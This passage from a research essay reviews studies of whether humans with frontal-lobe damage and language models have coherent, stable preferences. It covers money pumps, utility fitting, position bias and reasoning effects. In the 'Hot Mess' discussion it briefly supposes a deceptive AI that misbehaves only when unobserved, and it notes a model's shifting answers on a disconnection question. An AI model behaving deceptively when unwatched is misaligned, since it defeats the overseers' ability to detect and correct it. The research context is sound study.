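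Goldstein's argument applies mainly when a model answers questions in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and stick to them. He compares this to the theory of resolute choice, in which a person keeps to an earlier decision even when her current preferences favour something else. He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI, and that short conversations may be safer because they give an AI's preferences less time to settle. But an AI could avoid being exploited this way by keeping a record of its trades.

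### Pressure without a guarantee

Grace (2021) claims in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that advanced AI will have an incentive to become more coherent, not that it must be coherent. The agent might correct its own preferences, its makers might correct them, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

In one of her examples, a digital assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes that were the reason for upgrading. An outsider could rationalize this by supposing that the assistant wanted that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs the two inconsistently across decisions, it has a reason to change.

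Grace answers the objection that some utility function fits any behavior by arguing that what matters is the agent's internal state. In her example, two couples sit in parked cars, one enjoying the afternoon and the other deadlocked over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

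Her argument works less well for preferences that change over time. An assistant that always values red balls more highly on Tuesdays has no internal conflict, and so no reason of its own to change, but its owner may have a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to buy a red ball for $13 and the assistant then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money. For an AI with unstable preferences, much of the pressure to be coherent may therefore come from the people who bear the losses from its mistakes.

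Grace does not know how strong any of this pressure is. She notes that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. But she warns against inferring too much from this, because engineers have made computers do in decades what took human evolution far longer.

### Could reasoning repair the patients' choices?

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose primary author is also Grace, lists four conditions that an agent has to meet, or something close to them, before the risk of loss leads it to become coherent:

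1. It can detect that its preferences are incoherent.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
3. The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
4. It is able to change its preferences.

In the studies of pairwise choices, nobody offered to buy an item back or asked for consistent answers, so patients had little reason to make their choices consistent. Their variability therefore shows that being able to reason does not automatically make preferences stable, but patients might still be able to stabilize their choices if they had a reason to.

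The simplest repair would be a memory of past trades. Suppose a patient starts with chocolate bar B, pays a cent to swap it for A, and then finds that she favours B again. If she had written down that she already gave up B, she could follow a rule never to buy back anything she has traded away. With two items, she could then lose at most one cent. The rule works because buying B back would leave her with the bar she started with and two cents less, which is worse than having kept B, however she feels about the two bars today.

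This rule resembles Thornley's policy, but the patient would find it harder to follow. The woman with the job offers never had to act against a preference, because she had none between Oslo and the poorer Lisbon offer. The patient wants B now and would have to refuse it. That would require her to be resolute in Goldstein's sense, and nobody has tested whether people with vmPFC damage can do this.

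A study of monkeys gives some reason to think that rules could help correct unstable preferences. Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues (2009), in *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, found that damage to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, impaired monkeys' use of a strategy for earning rewards efficiently but not their ability to adjust when a reward lost value. Damage to the orbital prefrontal cortex impaired that adjustment but not the use of the strategy. This double dissociation suggests that an animal can still follow a strategy when it has trouble adjusting to changes in value. But the strategy was a way to earn rewards, and the task did not require the monkeys to use it to correct unstable preferences.

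Other findings suggest that repair would be difficult. According to the review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, vmPFC patients kept making bad choices in the Iowa gambling task even after repeated losses. They did much the same in a version where the penalties came first and the rewards later. If losing money does not change their behavior, they may fail AI Impacts' third condition. But both versions require players to abandon an early preference, which these patients are known to find difficult, and nobody had told them which decks were bad. A patient who already knows the rule against buying things back would not have to learn it by losing money.

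*Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses an experiment in which six vmPFC patients had specific difficulty adjusting their behavior when a goal changed. A patient who has spent an hour picking whatever appeals to her may therefore find it hard to start aiming for consistency when asked, even if she understands the request. Making the request before her first choice would avoid this problem.

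Studies of healthy people also provide indirect evidence. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* reports that mental fatigue makes people's attitudes to risk and their strategies more variable, and compares this to the effects of vmPFC damage. Perhaps mental effort normally helps keep preferences steady. If so, a patient might partly compensate for the injury by making more effort. But fatigue may also disturb valuation itself, and then the result would be weak evidence about reasoning.

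A patient who couldn't follow any of these rules could refuse all trades. That would protect her from every money pump, but she would also keep a bad item when a better one costs only a cent. She could miss fewer good trades by writing down a ranking on a calm day and trading only for items higher on the list. Even if the list were not perfectly accurate, it would keep her from paying for a series of trades that ends with the item she started with.

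None of these repairs would make her preferences stable. With the rule or the list, she would stop losing money but might still want a different chocolate bar every morning. An AI could protect itself the same way by keeping a record of its trades and refusing to buy anything back. The pressure to avoid exploitation might then change how the AI trades without giving it the stable goals that forecasters hope to reason from.

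## Whether coherence grows with capability in language models

If coherence comes with general intelligence, more capable language models should have more coherent preferences. Several studies have tested this prediction, with conflicting results, largely because they measure different things as coherence.

### Fitting a utility model to a model's choices

The best-known evidence in favor comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid strike that devastates Earth. They tested 18 open models, with sizes up to the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts during training.)

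1. They showed the model two events, labeled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. It could answer only with a letter.
2. They usually repeated the question ten times, did the same with the events in the opposite order, and combined the answers into a single percentage.
3. They fitted a utility model to these percentages.
4. They used the utility model to predict choices between pairs they had left out of the fit.

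The utility model treats the value of each event as a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0.4 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 80% of the time. If both spreads are 1, it should do so only 66% of the time. But no choice of means and spreads can make the kayak beat the horse, the horse beat a parrot and the parrot beat the kayak more than half the time each. A model with many circular preferences would therefore be hard to predict.

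The higher a model scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the more accurate the predictions were. Choice cycles also became rarer. In the largest models, they occurred in less than 1% of the triples of events that Mazeika and colleagues sampled, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, which is a stricter condition than having a consistent ranking.

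Choices between very unequal options, such as \$10 and the destruction of Earth, seldom produce cycles. This makes it hard to compare a cycle rate below 1% on a set that includes such options with the 2.75% that Enkavi and colleagues found in healthy people choosing between candy bars, which are much closer in value.

Like the error counts in patients, the cycle rate also mixes circular preferences with random variation in choices. A model that has one fixed ranking of three events but departs from it at random on 10% of choices will produce a cycle 9% of the time. If it departs on only 1% of choices, the cycle rate falls to about 1%. The improvement with scale could therefore mean only that larger models choose more steadily. That would still support the view that coherence comes with capability, since the patients seem to lack stability, but it would not show that small models have circular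 preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models are more similar to one another, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. If so, a larger model may have coherent preferences because it has absorbed more of the regularities in human writing, rather than because it has reasoned its way to them.

### Always answering A

Some language models favor an option because of its position or label. When GPT-4o had to choose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It always chose \$10,000 over the car and the car over \$1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that answering A expressed indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utility models considerably more accurate across a wide range of language models.

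This is a reasonable interpretation of the car example, but how a study handles position bias can change its results. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten developers and made them carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and most of the questions had been posted by people on Quora. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline.

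The experimenters put the two options in random order, so a model that always answered A would be choosing between them at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60. In a second experiment, with work tasks from 44 occupations, 13 models remained after the same kind of exclusion. The correlation among them was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

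Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because, they argue, choices are incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or an inconsistent utility function. That is fair if the bias overrides a real preference. But the bias may only settle choices between equally good options, and a shopper who takes the nearer of two equally good apples is not being incoherent. A study that offers each pair in only one order can't distinguish these two cases.

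The most capable models in this experiment were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger ones, and the trend may not continue in a straight line.

### Small models that already score well

Some recent results suggest that the gains from scale may have leveled off, at least on this kind of test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utility models predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven language models, in four areas including religions and policies. They predicted 93.6% of choices for Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports transitivity scores, where 1 is perfect, of 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B and 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. When an 8-billion-parameter model already scores 0.957,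 more capable models have little room to improve.

Even when accuracy is high, the remaining errors may have structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open-weight models and found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better than one noisy ranking. The number of rankings needed had no obvious relation to model size. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, but judging which of two jokes was funnier took about three.

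That work's argument against a single noisy ranking assumes equal noise on every option, so it does not by itself refute the utility model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets the noise differ between options. The utility model can accommodate some of the patterns, but not all of them. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of means and spreads can reproduce this cycle in its majority choices.

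### Making one option better by degrees

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function can always be fitted to a fixed set of choices. This is less damaging than it sounds, because predicting choices left out of the fit is much harder than describing those included in it. Their stronger point is that an agent with coherent values should also respond sensibly when the options change. For example, if it prefers a new medical treatment to a new park, it should still prefer the treatment when the treatment becomes more effective.

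Their test uses "ladders", each made of seven versions of one event that differ in a single valued feature. A ladder might run from a treatment that barely eases the symptoms to a complete cure. The middle version of each ladder is an event from *Utility Engineering*, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six. GPT-5.5 checked whether each version was better than the one below it. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all the checks.

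Ajayi and colleagues then had each model choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half the trials, for a total of 420,000 choices per model. For each ladder and comparison statement, they calculated how often the model chose each of the seven versions, which gave 3,000 seven-point curves. A curve passes their main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls as the versions get better.

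On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they nearly always preferred the better one. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on did so 99.4% of the time, but only 58.6% of its curves passed. So it could pick the better of two treatments when comparing them directly, and still choose that treatment over a park less often than it chose the worse one.

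Scores did not rise steadily with capability either. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3%, the larger Mini 54.1% and the full-size GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model that Wang and colleagues tested, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one. They did not test this, and they compared several sizes only in the GPT-5.4 family. Their results are good evidence against a steady rise with capability but can't rule out a loose overall trend like the one in the other studies.

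### How a coherent chooser can fail, and an indifferent one pass

A test of strict monotonicity often fails choosers whose preferences are orderly but whose choices are noisy. Suppose a chooser's probability of picking the treatment rises by exactly ten points per version, from 20% to 80%. With 20 trials per version, this chooser would fail more than 70% of the time, because a single drop anywhere fails the curve, and chance will often make a better version win fewer trials than the one below it.

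Ajayi and colleagues anticipate this objection and report three softer measures:

- **Closeness to a rising curve.** They found the never-falling curve that best fits each set of seven points. The average fit was 0.932, where 1 is perfect.
- **Presence of a trend.** In 77.2% of cases, a statistical test found that the model's choices followed the order of the versions.
- **Prediction.** A model fitted to 80% of the pairs had to tell, in the remaining 20%, the trials in which the language model chose the ladder version from those in which it did not. It ranked such trials correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the order of the versions.

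Language models therefore respond to the feature, and most failures are local dips in a curve that broadly rises. Chance is probably not the main cause of the dips, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer each time, and most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Small differences in wording may be changing the models' answers. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighboring versions may also be too similar for a model to tell apart when it compares them with something unrelated.

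The strict test has the opposite flaw, because a flat curve never falls and so always passes. A model that chose the park every time, whatever the treatment's quality, would score 100%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score, 80.1%, but also the lowest share of curves with a significant trend, 58.0%, and its average curve was nearly flat. A flat curve is reasonable if the park really is better than every version of the treatment, but passing this way is weak evidence of coherence.

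GLM-4.5 Base, a model that has had only its initial training on text, is at the other extreme. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, even though their average closeness to a rising curve, 0.964, was among the best. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting choices, so exact ties are very unlikely, and even a tiny dip fails the curve. The strict score seems to depend on both how decisive a model's answers are and how well they fit together.

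Coherence also varied by subject, with religion and personal freedom lowest and life and species highest. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text, and argue that noise alone would affect all subjects equally. But noise does more damage when two options are close in value, so its effect could differ between subjects. Their comparison also relies on one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

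### What reasoning adds

Comparing small and large models is a poor test of whether reasoning produces coherence, because a larger model is better at almost everything and may also have better internal signals of value. A more informative test compares the same model with reasoning off and with reasoning on, when it writes out a chain of thought before answering. This comes closer to testing step 4 of the argument from the patients, the claim that reasoning cannot supply what a valuation system does.

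| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

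Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the strict score in five of them and lowered it by almost nine points in the sixth, GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The gains were large at every size of GPT-5.4, and Nano with reasoning outscored full-size GPT-5.4 without it.

But the share of curves with a significant trend fell in all six. Reasoning may have made the models more decisive, so they picked the same side at every step and produced more flat curves. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because closeness to a rising curve improved at all three sizes of GPT-5.4, most in Nano, from 0.853 to 0.928. Recounting without the flat curves would show how much of the gain is real.

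Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating new ones. Their evidence is that reasoning helped least in the subjects where the models were least coherent. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 rose only from 7% to 10% on religion, for example, but from 56% to 90% on life and species. Across the three sizes of GPT-5.4, however, the least coherent model gained the most.

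If their interpretation is right, coherence could still need something besides reasoning. A patient with vmPFC damage who thinks longer about two chocolate bars can only use the values still available to her, and the same may be true of a language model. But the results weaken any claim that reasoning makes no difference to coherence.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

A third line of work seems to show that capable models can become less coherent. It began with a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher then at Google, who proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and more like a "hot mess". In a small survey for the post, four people listed a total of 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single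 fixed goal could explain their behavior. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

The researcher sensibly kept the hypothesis from the participants, but the survey still measured only the impressions of 11 raters. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commentary on the post, says that the raters were friends of the post's author and that the post's arguments are too weak to support its conclusion. People can also name a single goal more easily for a simple creature than for a government, even if the government pursues its many goals efficiently.

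Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with measurements of error. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, is one of the authors. They divide a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose answers are right on average but scattered scores 1.

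The table works this out for a question with two possible answers, using the Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper.

| How often the model is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of attempts | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 50% of attempts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 90% of attempts | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

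On a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals the share of correct answers, so a model can become more "incoherent" by this measure just by answering correctly more often. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine times the error-incoherence of one that is right 10% of the time, although their answers vary equally.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at each. They also gave the science and general-knowledge questions to Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models.

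The clearest result is that models had higher error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence even though they were about as accurate. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning raises error-incoherence, because a model that is uncertain between two answers may both reason for longer and answer less predictably.

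Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A model can therefore benefit from being allowed to think longer, even if its answers are least consistent on the questions where it happens to think longest. That pattern need not conflict with the finding that reasoning improves ladder scores. Averaging the answers from several attempts helped more than a larger budget, since it reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts.

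Results by model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these networks made smaller errors, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose.

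They therefore predict that failures of advanced AI will tend to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, replies that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. It also points out that a model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent while making hardly any errors, so incoherence in this sense is no reassurance about a superintelligent system.

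Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper but defended the paper itself. Two of its three comparisons by intelligence, the survey and the imitation task, showed a clear rise. On the example of a model with tiny errors, he replied that any unintended goals would at least differ between copies of the model and over time, whereas a deceptive AI would show bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This holds for an AI that does the same harmful thing on every attempt, but one that misbehaved only when it thought nobody was watching could produce a lot of variance while keeping a single goal.

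Another author of the paper conceded in the post's comments that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent preferences

The change of name matters because a person can make inconsistent errors while having stable preferences. A darts player who always aims for the bullseye but misses in a different direction each time has high variance even though the goal never changes. A model can also have circular preferences and zero variance, if it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A on every attempt.

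Error-incoherence also requires a right answer, and the question of whether soup is better than curry has none. The variance alone still applies to preferences. It measures how much answers to one question change between attempts, much like the choice variability that Yu and colleagues found in patients.

Hägele and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they removed the answer options from the safety questions and let the models reply freely. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how much the replies varied. The replies generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer. In the multiple-choice version, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected. The researchers picked that question because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so the model answered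 most other questions more consistently.

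## Testing whether a model's choices reflect stable preferences

Researchers who test a language model's preferences have to tell a shifting ranking from no ranking at all, as Yu and colleagues had to with their patients. With a model, they can often read how likely it is to choose each option without asking 15 times. But the model's answer may depend on which option comes first or on the wording of the question, which makes the problem harder.

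### Ranking moral wrongs

*Do large language models rank moral values?*, by Katelyn Wasson and colleagues, reports the closest counterpart to the patient experiment. The researchers asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon (fairness) and a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture (physical care).

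The researchers used six groups of seven situations, ranging from most to least severe according to human raters. Seven situations make 21 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders. That gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all.

The models had to answer with only a number, 1 or 2. The researchers read the probabilities that the model gave each possible first token, rather than sampling answers. If a model gave 72% to "1" and 24% to "2", they would rescale the figures to 75% and 25%. On average, the two labels made up at least 98% of the total probability in every model, so this left out little of it.

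Wasson and colleagues then checked each set of 21 probabilities against three models of choice.

| Model of choice | What it requires | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A single weak ranking | In every pair, the higher-ranked principle has a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| A single firm ranking | In every pair, the higher-ranked principle has a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

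A model that chose each option in every pair exactly 50% of the time would fit both the weak ranking and the mixture, but a model without preferences would hardly ever land on exactly 50%. It would lean slightly towards one option in each pair, and only 0.24% of the possible patterns of leanings follow a ranking. If the leanings were random, the most likely number of sets to fit a weak ranking would be zero out of 60. The 36 sets that did fit are therefore good evidence that the answers have some structure, even if most of the rankings are weak.

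The models differed a lot.

| Model | Weak ranking (of 12) | Firm ranking (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Same ranking in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single weak ranking, so allowing for several rankings did not explain any of the sets with cycles. The other 24 sets fit none of the three models. A set can fit a weak ranking but no mixture if its probabilities are too uneven, as with the imaginary lecturer who made her three choices 90%, 90% and 70% of the time.

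### Presentation order

Swapping which situation came first changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes were small. In DeepSeek's third group, for example, only fairness and emotional care traded places, and they were next to each other in the ranking.

Other changes were drastic. Gemini's two rankings for the fifth group are almost exact opposites. In one order, it ranked a man lashing his pony as the worst of the seven situations and a coach celebrating with the team that had just beaten his own as the least bad. In the other order, these two swapped places. In 20 of the 21 pairs, Gemini's choices tended to follow position on the list rather than the situation itself.

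A transitivity test does not detect a bias toward whichever option is listed first. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and a researcher lists each pair of options from A, B and C in alphabetical order. The model will choose A over B, B over C and A over C every time, which is a perfect ranking. If she reverses the order, the model will rank them C, B, A just as consistently. Both rankings pass the test for a weak ranking. If she averages the results from the two orders, every pair comes to 50%, and the model passes the mixture test, as a model choosing at random would. She can discover the bias only by comparing the two orders.

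Four comparisons gave the same result both times. Two of them produced rankings, both from GPT-5.2. The other two produced cycles, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, over the same three scenarios: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy insulting a woman's looks, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. These cycles are the closest thing in the results to a fixed circular preference. The published table doesn't give their probabilities, though, so the preferences within each cycle may have been slight.

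### Averages that look like rankings

Researchers often average a model's answers over many prompts before analyzing them. Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets. The averaged answers from four of the five models fit both a weak ranking and a mixture, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averaged answers passed the mixture test, although its answers had failed that test in each of the 12 sets.

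An invented example shows how averaging can do this.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Pattern | Triangle sum (must be 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 1.6 |
| Set 2 | 30% | 30% | 90% | A beats C, C beats B, B beats A | −0.3 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 55% | A, B, C | 0.65 |

Both sets of choices are circular, but in opposite directions, and their average is a consistent ranking that the chooser never followed. Averaging sets that fail the mixture test can produce one that passes, but averaging sets that pass never produces one that fails.

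The researchers say the tidy rankings are an artifact and matched no individual set. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in the researchers' table GPT-5.2 follows its averaged ranking in both versions of the fourth group.

"Artifact" may also be too strong a word. The paper lists how wrong human raters thought each situation was. Averaging those ratings over the six groups gives the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same, except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. So the models' averages probably contain information about how bad the situations are, but they don't describe how a model answers any one prompt, and users give it one prompt at a time.

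Wasson and colleagues averaged over both the two orders and the six groups, so it is unclear which step made the rankings tidy. Averaging over the two orders cancels position bias, which is why Mazeika and colleagues did it in *Utility Engineering*. Averaging over the six groups is harder to defend, because it mixes judgments about different situations. Wasson and colleagues have released the probabilities, so someone could average over only the two orders and test the resulting 30 sets.

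### Comparison with the patient test

The patients passed the mixture test in all 39 cases, and the language models passed in 13 of 60. The two tests differ in several ways, so these results don't show that the models' preferences are much less orderly than the patients'.

Yu and colleagues allowed for chance. Wasson and colleagues instead treated the probabilities as exact, since the same prompt returns the same numbers each time. Their methods section mentions a small tolerance for rounding in the computer's arithmetic, but it has a placeholder where the value should be, and a rounding tolerance would not account for sampling error.

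An exact test can fail a model that almost always makes the same choices. Suppose a model chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time and A over C 97% of the time. The model fails because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, which is above the limit of 1, but a violation this small would be undetectable in a person with 15 repetitions. This may be why at least three of the eight sets that fit a firm ranking did not fit a mixture.

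But the allowance for chance does not explain most of the gap. Even if Yu and colleagues had counted every violation, however small, 105 of their 129 tests would still have passed, including 34 of the 39 on patients.

The number of options matters more. About 12% of all possible patterns of winners are consistent with a ranking when there are five options, but only 0.24% are when there are seven. Choices among seven options must also meet conditions beyond the triangle inequality. Anyone whose choices are slightly irregular is therefore more likely to fail a test with seven options than one with five.

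The patient test also relied on averaging, because Yu and colleagues pooled each patient's 15 answers to a pair, regardless of which item was on the left. Pooling would have hidden any tendency to pick the item on the left. The language models' pooled results are therefore the fairer comparison, and four of the five models passed on pooled data. The patients' answers could be tested separately for each left-right order, but with only seven or eight answers per pair, the test would be weak.

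Wasson and colleagues also turned reasoning off in every model, because they could not read the probabilities after a model had reasoned. They left out Anthropic's Claude models, which do not provide the probabilities. Reasoning changed the scores considerably in the ladder tests by Ajayi and colleagues, so the results from Wasson and colleagues may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

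### Asking the same thing another way

A stable preference should also stay the same when the question is reworded. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young, used four wordings of each question, with the options in both orders and randomly labelled. Even when the wording and order were fixed, the inconsistencies were too large to be explained by one ranking with equal noise on every option, so changes in the prompt are not the only source of inconsistency.

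A mixture of rankings can predict choices better than a single ranking without reproducing every probability exactly. Their finding that a mixture often predicted choices best is therefore compatible with the low pass rate for mixtures in the moral test, although the two results seem to conflict. They compared predictions for pairs they had left out, and their mixtures allowed for some random answers.

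They also included questions of fact, which serve the same purpose as the perceptual tasks in the patient studies. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, the best-fitting mixture of rankings placed Denver third in two rankings and 41st in the most common one. Denver is 19th. Several models were inconsistent about facts in this way, so a model's inconsistent moral choices may come from uncertainty rather than from anything specific to values.

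Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for prices in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most \$200 for one hotel room and \$260 for another, and the rooms cost \$150 and \$180. The first room is then worth \$50 more than its price and the second \$80 more, so the person would be indifferent between them if the second cost another \$30. If the model gives \$10 when asked directly for that increase, no single set of values fits its answers.

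Ford and colleagues asked each question repeatedly, because random variation averages out over many answers while a real contradiction remains. They found large contradictions for flights, apartments and hotels, especially between the two kinds of question. The models were guessing what somebody else would want, so this is evidence about the models' judgments of value rather than their own preferences. The results still show that a model's answers to each question can be steady while its answers to different questions contradict each other.

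### Letting a model decline to choose

Most of these experiments force a choice. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also let models answer "equal preference" or "depends". They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. To get stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values mattered more in the abstract. To get revealed preferences, they had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. They measured how well the two resulting rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

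When the researchers required models to answer both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement between the two sets of answers varied widely from model to model. Agreement rose when models could decline only the abstract questions, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them.

The rise occurred because the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so each neutral answer in effect removed a comparison on which the model had no strong preference. The fall is partly due to missing data, since some models rarely chose an option in a dilemma and the few remaining choices produced a poor ranking. The gap between stated and revealed preferences is therefore not a fixed property of a model.

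The relation between agreement and capability also depended on the format. Among 16 models with capability scores, more capable ones had a smaller gap when they could decline only the abstract questions (a correlation of 0.58). The relation was not significant with the other two formats.

Mahajan and colleagues treat neutral answers as a sign that a preference is weak or undetermined. Some of these answers may reflect what Elliott Thornley calls preferential gaps, where a model prefers neither option even after one is made slightly better. "Depends" can also be a sensible reply to a question that leaves out details. Forced-choice tests hide all of this, because a model that would otherwise decline to choose may produce the same noisy percentages as one whose ranking keeps changing.

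The researchers also tried to bring each model's choices in line with its stated ranking by putting that ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This made a few models more consistent with their rankings, but it made many others, including those in the Claude family, less consistent. A written list might make a patient's choices more consistent, but it did not reliably do so for these models.

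### Preferences with something at stake

A ranking that passes all these checks might still affect only a model's answers to questions about its preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank possible donation recipients, then looked for effects of the ranking on other behavior. When a user asked where to donate, all five models gave advice that closely matched their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less.

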